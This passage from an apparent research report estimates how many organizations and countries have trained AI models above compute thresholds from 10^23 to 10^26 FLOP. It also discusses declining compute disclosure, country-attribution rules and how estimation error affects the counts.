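The hardware figures are consistent with the result. Half as many chips, each performing half as many operations per second because of the more precise number format, do a quarter of the work in the same time. But the revision is an attempt to fit the new information, and other combinations of values would fit it equally well. It is mainly useful for showing how wrong a careful outsider's estimate could be. Two changes of a factor of two or less, in the number of parameters and in the tokens per parameter, together change the compute estimate fourfold, because the number of tokens depends on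 both.

The statement also weakens arguments based on a developer's resources, which Epoch AI relies on for several models when it has no other evidence. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary describes the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in a little over four days. Anthropic clearly had enough hardware by then to train every Claude model above the threshold, and mostly chose not to. Owning a large cluster is therefore much weaker evidence of the size of a company's largest training run than it was when a single run used most of a developer's chips.

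IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish explains the gap by attributing many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute. He expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the algorithm research. He has no data on other developers' training runs, but Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that's correct, it would be unsafe to assume that OpenAI's or Google's models are also mostly below 10^26 FLOP.

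The report also contains some evidence about the next threshold down, 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the line for regulating large developers' models to 10^25. McCandlish says the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it would cover more Claude models. That only makes sense if several of them were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. So although "far less" than 10^26 could by itself mean less than 10^25, Anthropic almost certainly belongs in the 2026 count at 10^25.

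### Google and Meta

No public estimate places a Google model above 10^26 FLOP. The highest figure for a Google model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023). Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judged that both had probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but graded this speculative. It did not estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from test scores because newer training methods would have made the estimate too high.

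To pass 10^26 FLOP, Google would have had to double the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra at some point in the following three years. It had enough hardware to do so many times over. Epoch AI estimates that Google and four other companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It would be surprising if Google never passed the threshold, but Anthropic's example shows that a company can advance without such an increase. Google is therefore best counted separately from organizations for which there is at least an estimate of a model above the threshold.

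There is less reason to include Meta. Epoch AI's largest figure for the company is for the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, which would have reached only about half the threshold. Meta may have trained something larger since, but the only reason to count it is that it is one of the five hardware owners.

### Why pretraining loss can't replace compute

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published records of their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins, not how much compute was used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record on 22 November. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

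Loss does depend on compute. Researchers often describe the relationship with a curve of this form:

loss = E + A ÷ (k × C)^α

C is the compute used in pre-training. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants that set how high the curve starts and how quickly it falls. k is efficiency, which rises when researchers find better data or training methods. Because k and C appear only as a product, a developer that triples k gets the same loss from a third of the compute, and someone who sees only the loss can't tell whether k or C changed.

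This correction is substantial in 2026. Nesov estimates that methods that became available during the year made a given amount of compute about three times as effective. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a model of the same ability would now take about 10^26. The two models would have similar losses, but only the first would be clearly above the threshold.

Some people prefer loss to compute as a measure of progress for this reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that loss is a better basis for limits on AI development because so much of the recent acceleration comes from gains in efficiency. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits partly based on loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. A loss limit would apply to a capable model trained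 with little compute, but it can't be used to count the organizations that have passed 10^26 FLOP.

The curves do show that both companies have unreleased models. OpenAI's curve includes one from November 2026. Anthropic's ends with three, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is a marked improvement on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable released model. A count based on releases omits all of them, whatever their training compute. Nesov guesses that none of Anthropic's three is larger than the Fable series. He expects a larger model to come from a run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, which he estimates at about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

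### The decline in disclosure

When Epoch AI estimated the compute of GPT-4-era models, it could often find a parameter count, a token count or a description of the cluster. These details are now much harder to find for the largest models. Stanford HAI reports in the 2026 AI Index that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training length for several of their most resource-intensive models. Both ways of calculating compute rely on these figures. Reported parameter counts for notable models have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks they understate the real growth because the largest developers have stopped reporting.

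Developers are also disclosing less about aspects of their models other than compute. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and made the code fully open for only four. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI says major gaps remain on subjects including computing resources.

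Stanford HAI was nevertheless fairly unconcerned about training compute, which it said "can be estimated independently". By the end of 2026, this was no longer true of the models that matter most at 10^26 FLOP. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, finds that half of the models in Our World in Data's chart of notable AI models have no compute figure, and that these are mostly frontier models. Almost none of the leading models released in the preceding year has even a rough estimate, and none of the developers on her timeline of leading models reported a figure directly.

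A table that filters Epoch AI's records for training compute above 10^26 FLOP will list much the same developers in December 2026 as it did in mid-2025, regardless of what anyone has trained since. A flat count would reflect the lack of new compute estimates as much as any end to growth in the number of developers. The developers most likely to be missing are those with the largest models.

On 7 December, in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data (2026) called on AI companies to publish the training compute of their models. They argue that this would take little time because the companies already have the numbers. Ritchie, a co-author, adds that the companies need them to report to regulators anyway.

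They want the figures because increasing compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections that take years to build, whereas improving methods does not. If most recent progress has come from compute, those physical limits could eventually slow it down, but if most has come from better methods, progress could speed up with little warning. McCandlish's statement, three days earlier, was evidence that better methods had driven most of the progress at one company, but it gave an upper bound for an unnamed majority of models, not a figure for each.

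In a comment on Ritchie's post, Kevin Lacker objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. The first objection has some merit, since companies might leave out post-training or the compute of a base model. Nesov had the same problem with McCandlish's figure, which didn't specify a number format. But a published figure with a sentence on what it covers would be far better than an estimate that can be wrong by a factor of 30. The second objection matters less for thresholds, which count operations regardless of the chip.

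Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes how the company divides its compute between uses. This breakdown covers the whole company rather than a single training run, so it doesn't directly help with the count. An accompanying plan would give outside evaluators the same access to internal data as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which could let them check a claim like McCandlish's.

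### New organizations above 10^25 FLOP

Twelve organizations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Alibaba is the best candidate to have become the thirteenth by the end of that year.

| Period | Organizations | Annual count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Huawei, OpenAI, xAI, and probably Alibaba | 5 or 6 | 12 or 13 |
| 2026 to early December | Anthropic, by implication of McCandlish's remarks; almost certainly Google, OpenAI and xAI | probably at least 4 | at least 12 or 13 |

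None of the companies named for 2026 has published a compute figure for a model from that year, so their inclusion is an inference and the counts are minimums.

Stanford HAI's list of 20 organizations with notable models from 2025 is a good place to look for newcomers, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs enough to make almost any model notable. Eight of the 20 were already among the twelve. Another five, four universities or university institutes and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, are unlikely to have paid for a run of this size. That leaves seven companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, DeepSeek, LG, MiniMax and Moonshot.

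For three of them, the active parameter and training token counts of a major 2025 model are available, and the formula puts each model well below the threshold.

| Developer | Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion, if the same as smaller Qwen3 models | 4.8 × 10^24 | 76 trillion |
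| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | about 30 billion | about 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 56 trillion |

The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover pre-training only. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a reasoning model, so its post-training compute was probably not negligible, but it would have had to be twice the pre-training compute to bring the model above 10^25 FLOP. Both companies were known in 2025 for getting good results with little compute, and there is no good reason to count either for that year. Both could have crossed the threshold since then. A model with twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek-R1-0528, trained on twice as many tokens, would be above it.

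Alibaba has a larger model, Qwen3-Max. Stanford HAI plots it in charts of both training data and training compute, which means that Epoch AI had figures for it by February 2026. Whether it passed 10^25 FLOP depends mainly on how many of its parameters are active. Suppose that it trained on 36 trillion tokens, like the smaller Qwen3 models:

| Assumption about Qwen3-Max | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
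|---|---|---|
| As few active parameters as Kimi K2 | 30 billion | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Just enough to reach the threshold | 46 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| One trillion parameters in total, with the same share active as in Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 billion | 2.0 × 10^25 |

Very large mixture-of-experts models often activate a smaller share of their parameters, so the last row is probably too high. But 46 billion active parameters is only about twice the number in Qwen3-235B-A22B, and a flagship model could easily have more. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also fell only about a quarter short of the threshold in 2024. Alibaba more likely than not crossed it in 2025, but the estimate is too close to the threshold to be sure.

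It is unclear whether Ant Group, Baidu, LG or MiniMax crossed 10^26 FLOP. Baidu and LG were among the first organizations counted above 10^24 FLOP, but those counts relied on doubtful estimates, so they are weak evidence about whether either crossed the higher threshold.

Microsoft and Amazon are the most puzzling cases because they are among the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, yet neither is among Stanford HAI's 20 organizations for 2025. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, small by their standards, would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. But much of their hardware serves other developers. Amazon's site at New Carlisle serves Anthropic, and Microsoft's data center in Arizona is part of the evidence for the size of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If Amazon or Microsoft has trained a model of its own above the threshold, it has not published the parameter and token counts that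 would show it. Adding both because of their chips would raise the count from 13 to 15 with no evidence of a run.

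## The countries where the organizations are based

By the end of 2023, organizations from at least six countries had trained a model with more than 10^23 FLOP, and organizations from four had passed 10^24, but only American companies had passed 10^25. Chinese, French and Saudi organizations passed 10^25 in 2024. The organizations that had probably passed 10^26 by December 2026 are all American.

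The table groups the cumulative counts by headquarters location. It treats DeepMind as British, Google as American, and SenseTime, which is based in Hong Kong, as Chinese.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Organizations | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | End of 2018 and 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | United Kingdom 1 |
| 10^23 | End of 2020 | 3 | 2 | 0 | United Kingdom 1 |
| 10^23 | End of 2021 | at least 9 | 4 | 2 | Israel 1, South Korea 1, United Kingdom 1 |
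| 10^23 | End of 2022 | at least 10 | 5 | 2 | Israel 1, South Korea 1, United Kingdom 1 |
| 10^23 | End of 2023 | at least 29 | 9 | 15 | South Korea 2, Israel 1, United Arab Emirates 1, United Kingdom 1 |
| 10^24 | End of 2021 | 6 | 3 | 2 | South Korea 1 |
| 10^24 | End of 2022 | 7 | 4 | 2 | South Korea 1 |
| 10^24 | End of 2023 | 19 | 8 | 8 | South Korea 2, United Arab Emirates 1 |
| 10^25 | End of 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | none |
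| 10^25 | End of 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 |
| 10^25 | June 2025 | 12 | 7 | 3 | France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 |
| 10^25 | End of 2025, with Alibaba | 13 | 7 | 4 | France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 |
| 10^26 | December 2026 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 0 | none |

### Above 10^23 FLOP, more Chinese organizations but more American models

At the end of 2023, 15 of the organizations that had trained models above 10^23 FLOP were based in China and nine in the United States. The United States had more models, however. In their April 2024 census, Rahman and colleagues attributed 43 of the 81 models to the United States, 19 to China and six to the United Kingdom. Ten more each came from a single other country, and three were multinational collaborations.

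The two rankings differ because a few American companies had each trained many models. Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models above the threshold. Of the 15 Chinese organizations, 13 first crossed 10^23 FLOP in 2023. Some of them crossed it together, as Tsinghua University and BioMap did. Counting each partnership as one developer would lower the Chinese total from 15 to about 13, still well above the American one.

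Chinese developers may also be easier to count, because they publish more. The public could download 12 of the 19 Chinese models in the census, compared with 38 of all 81, and the developer of a downloadable model usually states its size. But Epoch AI warns that it may cover Chinese models less well than others, despite a focused effort to find them. The count of 29 also leaves out smaller developers everywhere, including those the census found in Russia, Germany, Japan and Finland. Adding those four would bring the number of countries with developers above 10^23 FLOP to about ten.

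Rahman and colleagues give a higher number, 18 countries, but that includes countries that only took part in someone else's project. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the ten models from other single countries account for at most 13, so at least five countries must come from the three multinational models. Two of those models are Google DeepMind's and probably involved only the United States and the United Kingdom, so the third, a large collaboration, may account for all five.

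By October 2024, when Epoch AI listed 221 large-scale models, the shares had hardly changed. The United States still had over half and China about a quarter. The European Union had 14 models and the United Kingdom had six, the same number as in April.

The list of countries has changed more than the shares. In August 2026, the series from Our World in Data named 20 countries and territories with at least one large-scale model:

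- **Asia and Oceania:** Australia, China, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- **Europe:** Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Poland, Russia, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- **North America:** Canada and the United States

Eleven months earlier, the same Our World in Data series had listed 22 countries. It had since added Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine and dropped Belgium, Brazil, India, Ireland and the Netherlands. The series is a running total, so a country can drop out only if someone removes its models from the data or attributes them elsewhere.

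Being on this list is weak evidence that a country has an organization able to train at this scale. An organization can put its country on the list by fine-tuning a large American or Chinese model, using little compute of its own, because the base model's compute counts toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Countries with one or two models are the most likely to be listed for this reason.

### From 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP

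At the end of 2023, the United States and China each had eight organizations that had trained models above 10^24 FLOP. If none of the models with doubtful 2021 estimates was really above the threshold, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory and LG would drop out. That would leave six organizations each from the United States and China, plus South Korea's KT and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

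The Chinese organizations first crossed the 10^24 FLOP threshold by much smaller margins than the American ones. For seven of the eight, the first model to cross it exceeded it by no more than 30%, and the figure for the eighth, SenseTime, is largely a guess. In the United States, the first models above the threshold from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and xAI all used more than 2.5 times that much compute. It is therefore not surprising that the two countries' counts diverged at the next threshold.

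The twelve organizations above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 were seven American companies, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Grouping the 33 models on the list from Epoch AI in the same way gives the United States a much larger share:

| Country | Organizations | Share of organizations | Models | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 58% | 26 | 79% |
| China | 3 | 25% | 4 | 12% |
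| France | 1 | 8% | 2 | 6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 8% | 1 | 3% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 26 American models. No organization outside the United States has more than two models on the list.

The French and Saudi entries each depend on one company. France would drop out of the table if Mistral AI's models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and Saudi Arabia would drop out if Aramco's "data points" were not tokens. The number of countries at that threshold could therefore be as low as two.

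China's count is also uncertain. Huawei's inclusion is well supported, but the evidence for Zhipu AI and ByteDance is weak. Epoch AI's data give another reason to doubt Zhipu AI's inclusion. A database extract lists 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP each for the company's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, both from 2025. That is about an eighth of what Epoch AI inferred from test scores for the company's 2024 model, GLM-4-Plus. A developer can use less compute for a later model, but the gap makes the older estimate look too high.

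The same extract strengthens the case for counting Alibaba as the thirteenth organization. It lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but labels the figure "Speculative", so Alibaba is still only a probable member of the group.

Other Chinese developers were close to the threshold at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0 × 10^24. Either company would cross the threshold by using about two and a half times as much compute for its next large model. An increase of that size within a year would not be unusual. Epoch AI's study of Chinese training runs, which used data from January 2025, found that compute for the ten largest Chinese models had been growing by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 for the rest of the world. At those rates, more Chinese organizations would keep crossing any fixed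 threshold, but the largest Chinese training runs would fall further behind the largest runs elsewhere.

#### Possible newcomers in 2026

The food-delivery company Meituan is a plausible Chinese addition for 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that its LongCat-2.0 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and that Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese-made processors. If LongCat-2.0 trained on 36 trillion tokens, like the smaller Qwen3 models, it would need about 46 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, or just under 3% of its total. The active share for Qwen3-235B-A22B is about 9%. LongCat-2.0 could well be above the threshold, but Meituan can't be counted without the model's number of active parameters and training tokens.

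South Korea is the most likely new country above 10^25 FLOP, because it already had two organizations above 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and its government is paying for larger models. According to *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (吳, 2026), the government plans to spend 530 billion won by 2027 on a competition in which companies train models from scratch. One entrant, Upstage, trained its 100-billion-parameter Solar Open model on 20 trillion tokens. Training would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if every parameter were active on every token. The model would need at least 83 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is unlikely for a recent model of that size. SK Telecom's model has 519 billion parameters but activates only some of them at a time, so its size alone doesn't show that it passed 10^25 FLOP.

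### Above 10^26 FLOP, only American companies

xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so the country breakdown at 10^26 FLOP is more certain than the number of organizations. Epoch AI's extract shows the difference. It has a lower figure for Grok 3 than the mid-2025 list, 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 4.6 × 10^26, and no figure at all for Claude Opus 4. Deciding that Opus 4 was below the threshold could remove Anthropic from the 2025 count, but the United States would still be the only country in it.

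No public estimate puts a Chinese model near 10^26 FLOP. Qwen3-Max would have needed almost seven times its estimated compute to reach that threshold. Chinese developers may have trained larger models in 2026, since Alibaba and others don't publish the compute used for their biggest models, but there is no evidence that any of these models passed the threshold.

The gap in compute is only a rough guide to the gap in ability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many test scores, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The analysis runs to the end of 2025, when the largest known American training run had used more than 30 times the compute of Qwen3-Max, China's largest in the extract.

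### How a model gets its country

Assigning a country is simple for a company like Mistral AI, whose only headquarters is in Paris. It is harder for joint projects and for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. In the census, Rahman and colleagues classified DeepMind's models as British until the April 2023 merger, and Google DeepMind's as multinational afterwards. DeepMind trained all the models they credited solely to the United Kingdom.

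This explains why the British figure stayed at six between April and October 2024 while the database grew. Under that rule, the figure could rise only if a different British developer trained a model above 10^23 FLOP. The United Kingdom kept contributing to large models after its largest contributor moved to another category in 2023.

The later extract from Epoch AI's database lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Applying this method to the 10^25 list would add the United Kingdom as a fifth country without requiring a new organization, and would give it six models, more than China. The United Kingdom would also become a second country at 10^26 if Google passed that threshold, again without requiring a new organization.

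Other sources use different rules. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides each multinational model's compute equally among its countries, so that no compute is counted twice. The table shows how a Google DeepMind model released after the merger is counted under each rule.

| Source | Rule | Result for a Google DeepMind model |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Joint models have their own category | Multinational |
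| Epoch AI, database extract | All countries associated with the developer | United States and United Kingdom |
| Our World in Data | Countries of the authors' institutions | Can count for both |
| Stanford HAI | Any country where an author's institution is based | Can count for both |
| Poleg | Equal division of compute | Half to each |

Counting a model once for every country involved is reasonable for showing where people with the necessary skills work. It is less suitable for comparing national totals, because they can add up to more than the number of models. Dividing each model equally among the countries avoids that, but gives a country with one contributor the same share as a country with hundreds.

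Stanford HAI's figures also don't seem to follow its stated rule. The 2026 AI Index lists 12 notable models from Google in 2025 but only one from the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has many researchers in London, so counting every author's country should have produced a much higher British total. The most likely explanation is that the AI Index credited most of these models to the United States alone.

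Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute among notable models. That finding covers only models with a compute figure, so most of Google DeepMind's recent work doesn't count toward the total for either the United States or the United Kingdom.

None of these rules depends on where the chips are. DataHub, which republishes Epoch AI's files, describes the country field as the place where the developer is based and lists the training data center and cloud provider in separate fields. If a French company trains a model on rented servers in Sweden, the model counts as French. This is the right choice for a count of organizations, since renting a data center abroad doesn't change who trained the model. But readers can't tell from the figures how many countries have hosted a training run of a given size, and a country with many large data centers may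 have no organization in the count.

### What the AI Index counts by country

The AI Index is probably the most widely quoted source on national differences, but it counts notable models regardless of training compute. For 2025, the edition based on the February 2026 snapshot lists 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

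Of the 20 organizations it lists for 2025, however, ten are in mainland China, eight in the United States, one in South Korea and one in Hong Kong. The list omits some developers with a single model, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, it shows the same pattern as at 10^23 FLOP, where the United States had more models and China had more organizations. OpenAI and Google together account for 31 models.

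Stanford HAI raised the country figures within months. Its web page for the chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year. 吳 quoted these numbers on 8 June 2026, along with eight for South Korea.

| Country | February 2026 snapshot | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 | 18% |
| China | 30 | 35 | 17% |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 | 60% |

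The ratio between the United States and China was about 1.7 to one in both versions. LG had four of South Korea's original five models. Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* lists four models from LG and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. The three additional models therefore raised the number of Korean organizations from two to five, a larger proportional increase than in the number of models.

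The revision also casts doubt on the AI Index's conclusion that there were fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The February edition reports 95 for 2025 and 98 for 2024. The revision adds 17 models across these three countries, which would turn the decline into an increase unless the 2024 figure rose by a similar amount.

Totals over a longer period are more stable, but they reflect who led the field years ago. According to Asia Business Daily, the United States had 634 of the 948 notable models in Epoch AI's data by November 2025, and China had 133 (14%). China's share of the 2025 models is about twice as high.

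The AI Index compares the training compute of American and Chinese models and finds that the American ones use more. It cautions that the comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years, because American developers have not reported their compute. Epoch AI's extract likewise has compute figures for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from the second half of 2025, but none for the American models GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

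The missing compute figures probably make the American lead in compute look smaller than it is, because the models without figures include the strongest American releases. They affect the number of organizations less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all been counted at the 10^25 FLOP threshold by early 2024. An American company whose only large models date from late 2025 or 2026 would be easier to miss than a Chinese company that published its parameter and token counts.

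## How errors in compute estimates change the counts

When an organization's largest model is close to a threshold, a small error in its compute estimate can change whether the organization is counted. By June 2025, twelve organizations had trained a model with estimated compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. Allowing for errors, about ten of them were probably above the threshold, along with perhaps one or two others whose estimates were below it. The true number was most likely between 8 and 13.

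### The chance that one model is above a threshold

Each of Epoch AI's confidence labels is a 90% interval that extends by the same factor above and below the estimate, so it is natural to work with logarithms. Suppose that the logarithm of a model's true compute follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the logarithm of the estimate. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, so the chance that the model is above a threshold is:

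chance = Φ(1.645 × log(E ÷ T) ÷ log(f))

E is the estimate, T is the threshold, and f is the factor for the label. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

Huawei's Pangu Ultra has an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a factor of 3, so the number in parentheses is 1.645 × 0.041 ÷ 0.477 = 0.14, and the model's chance of being above 10^25 is 0.56. xAI's Grok 3 has an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 and the same factor, so its chance of being above 10^26 is 0.99. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 but a factor of 31, so its chance of being above 10^26 is only 0.58, about the same as Pangu Ultra's chance of being above 10^25.

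| Estimate ÷ threshold | Confident (3 times) | Likely (10 times) | Speculative (31 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

To have a 95% chance, a model needs an estimate that exceeds the threshold by the full factor of its label. Few models do.

These examples treat the grades that Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives its estimates (high-precision, low-precision and speculative) as equivalent to Confident, Likely and Speculative. A summer 2026 extract from Epoch AI's database mostly supports this assumption. It labels Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-2, both high-precision on the list, as Confident, and GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Mistral AI's two models, all low-precision, as Likely. But Grok 3 went from high-precision to Likely, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from low-precision to Speculative.

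A bigger problem is that even the narrowest label allows an error of a factor of three, which is far too much for a model whose developer published its parameter count and number of training tokens, as Huawei did for Pangu Ultra. If the compute estimate for Pangu Ultra is accurate to within a factor of 1.2, the probability that the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rises from 0.56 to 0.81.

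#### A narrower interval for GPT-4.5

When the inputs to an estimate have their own ranges, combining those ranges is better than using the label. Epoch AI gives 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster and training time. Utilization is probably between 30% and 50%, which is treated as a 90% interval in the table.

| Input | Range | Standard deviation of its base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
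| H100 chips | 40,000 to 100,000 | 0.155 |
| Days | 90 to 165 | 0.103 |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 0.067 |
| All three combined | | 0.198 |

If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.155² + 0.103² + 0.067²) = 0.198, and the 90% interval spans a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. With 16-bit numbers, the central estimate is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the chance that GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 is 0.98.

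The database extract has a somewhat higher estimate, 3.8 × 10^26, but the formula gives a chance of only 0.83 because the estimate is labeled Likely. The label makes OpenAI's place in the count look much less certain than the underlying evidence does.

### From models to organizations

The expected number of organizations above a threshold is the sum of each organization's probability of having trained at least one model above it. The hardest part is estimating that probability for an organization with several models, because only one has to exceed the threshold.

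Errors in the compute estimates for an organization's models are rarely independent. Epoch AI derived its figure for Inflection-2.5 from Inflection-2, and based its figure for Mistral Large 2 partly on Mistral Large. If OpenAI gets unusually high test scores for its compute, all the figures that Epoch AI inferred from those scores will be too high. If the errors were independent, two models that each had a 0.5 chance of being above a threshold would give the organization a 0.75 chance of having at least one above it. When the models share errors like these, a second model raises that chance by less.

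At the other extreme, a developer's errors are completely shared across its models, and the organization's chance of having exceeded the threshold is that of the model most likely to exceed it. The actual chance lies between these extremes. The table covers the twelve organizations but leaves out models without a compute figure and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth.

| Organization | Best model | Estimate (FLOP) | Assumed factor | Chance if errors are shared | Chance if errors are independent |
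|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 31 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
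| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.05 × 10^25 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Expected number** | | | | **9.5** | **10.3** |

Some of these chances are clearly wrong for individual organizations. NVIDIA's is too low, because it published its inputs and is almost certainly above the threshold. ByteDance's 0.91 is too high, because the evidence for Doubao-pro is an online post. Using the database's Speculative label for Doubao-pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, instead of the list's grades, reduces ByteDance's chance to 0.67, Google's to 0.78, and the lower total from 9.5 to 9.1.

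Organizations can also share the same error. Shared errors don't change the expected count, which is the sum of each organization's probability of being above the threshold, but they make the actual count more likely to be far from it. For example, Microsoft and NVIDIA are either both in the 2021 count at 10^24 FLOP or both out of it, because both depend on one joint model.

The same calculation for 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2023, with an unverified estimate treated as Speculative, gives about 13 organizations out of 19. The proportional drop is larger than at 10^25 because many organizations had only just crossed the lower threshold. The calculation is also too pessimistic for organizations that published good data, such as Alibaba.

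### Moving the threshold instead

A simpler test, which requires no assumptions about probability, is to double the threshold. This has the same effect on the counts as halving every estimate, so it shows what the counts would be if every estimate were twice the true value.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Organizations by June 2025 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | at least 14 | |
| 1 × 10^25 | 12 | Alibaba and Amazon drop out |
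| 1.5 × 10^25 | 9 | Aramco, Huawei and Inflection AI drop out |
| 2 × 10^25 | 8 | NVIDIA drops out |
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 | ByteDance and Mistral AI drop out |
| 4 × 10^25 | 4 | Meta and Zhipu AI drop out |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 reduces the count from twelve organizations to eight. This removes Aramco and Inflection AI, for which the evidence of exceeding 10^25 is weak, but also NVIDIA and Huawei, for which it is good. The test removes organizations whose estimates are close to 10^25, regardless of how reliable those estimates are.

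The count at 10^24 FLOP is more sensitive to these errors. At the end of 2023, 19 organizations were above that threshold. Twelve of them had first crossed it with a model trained with less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and of those twelve, only Inflection AI is known to have trained a much larger model that year. Doubling the threshold would leave about eight organizations.

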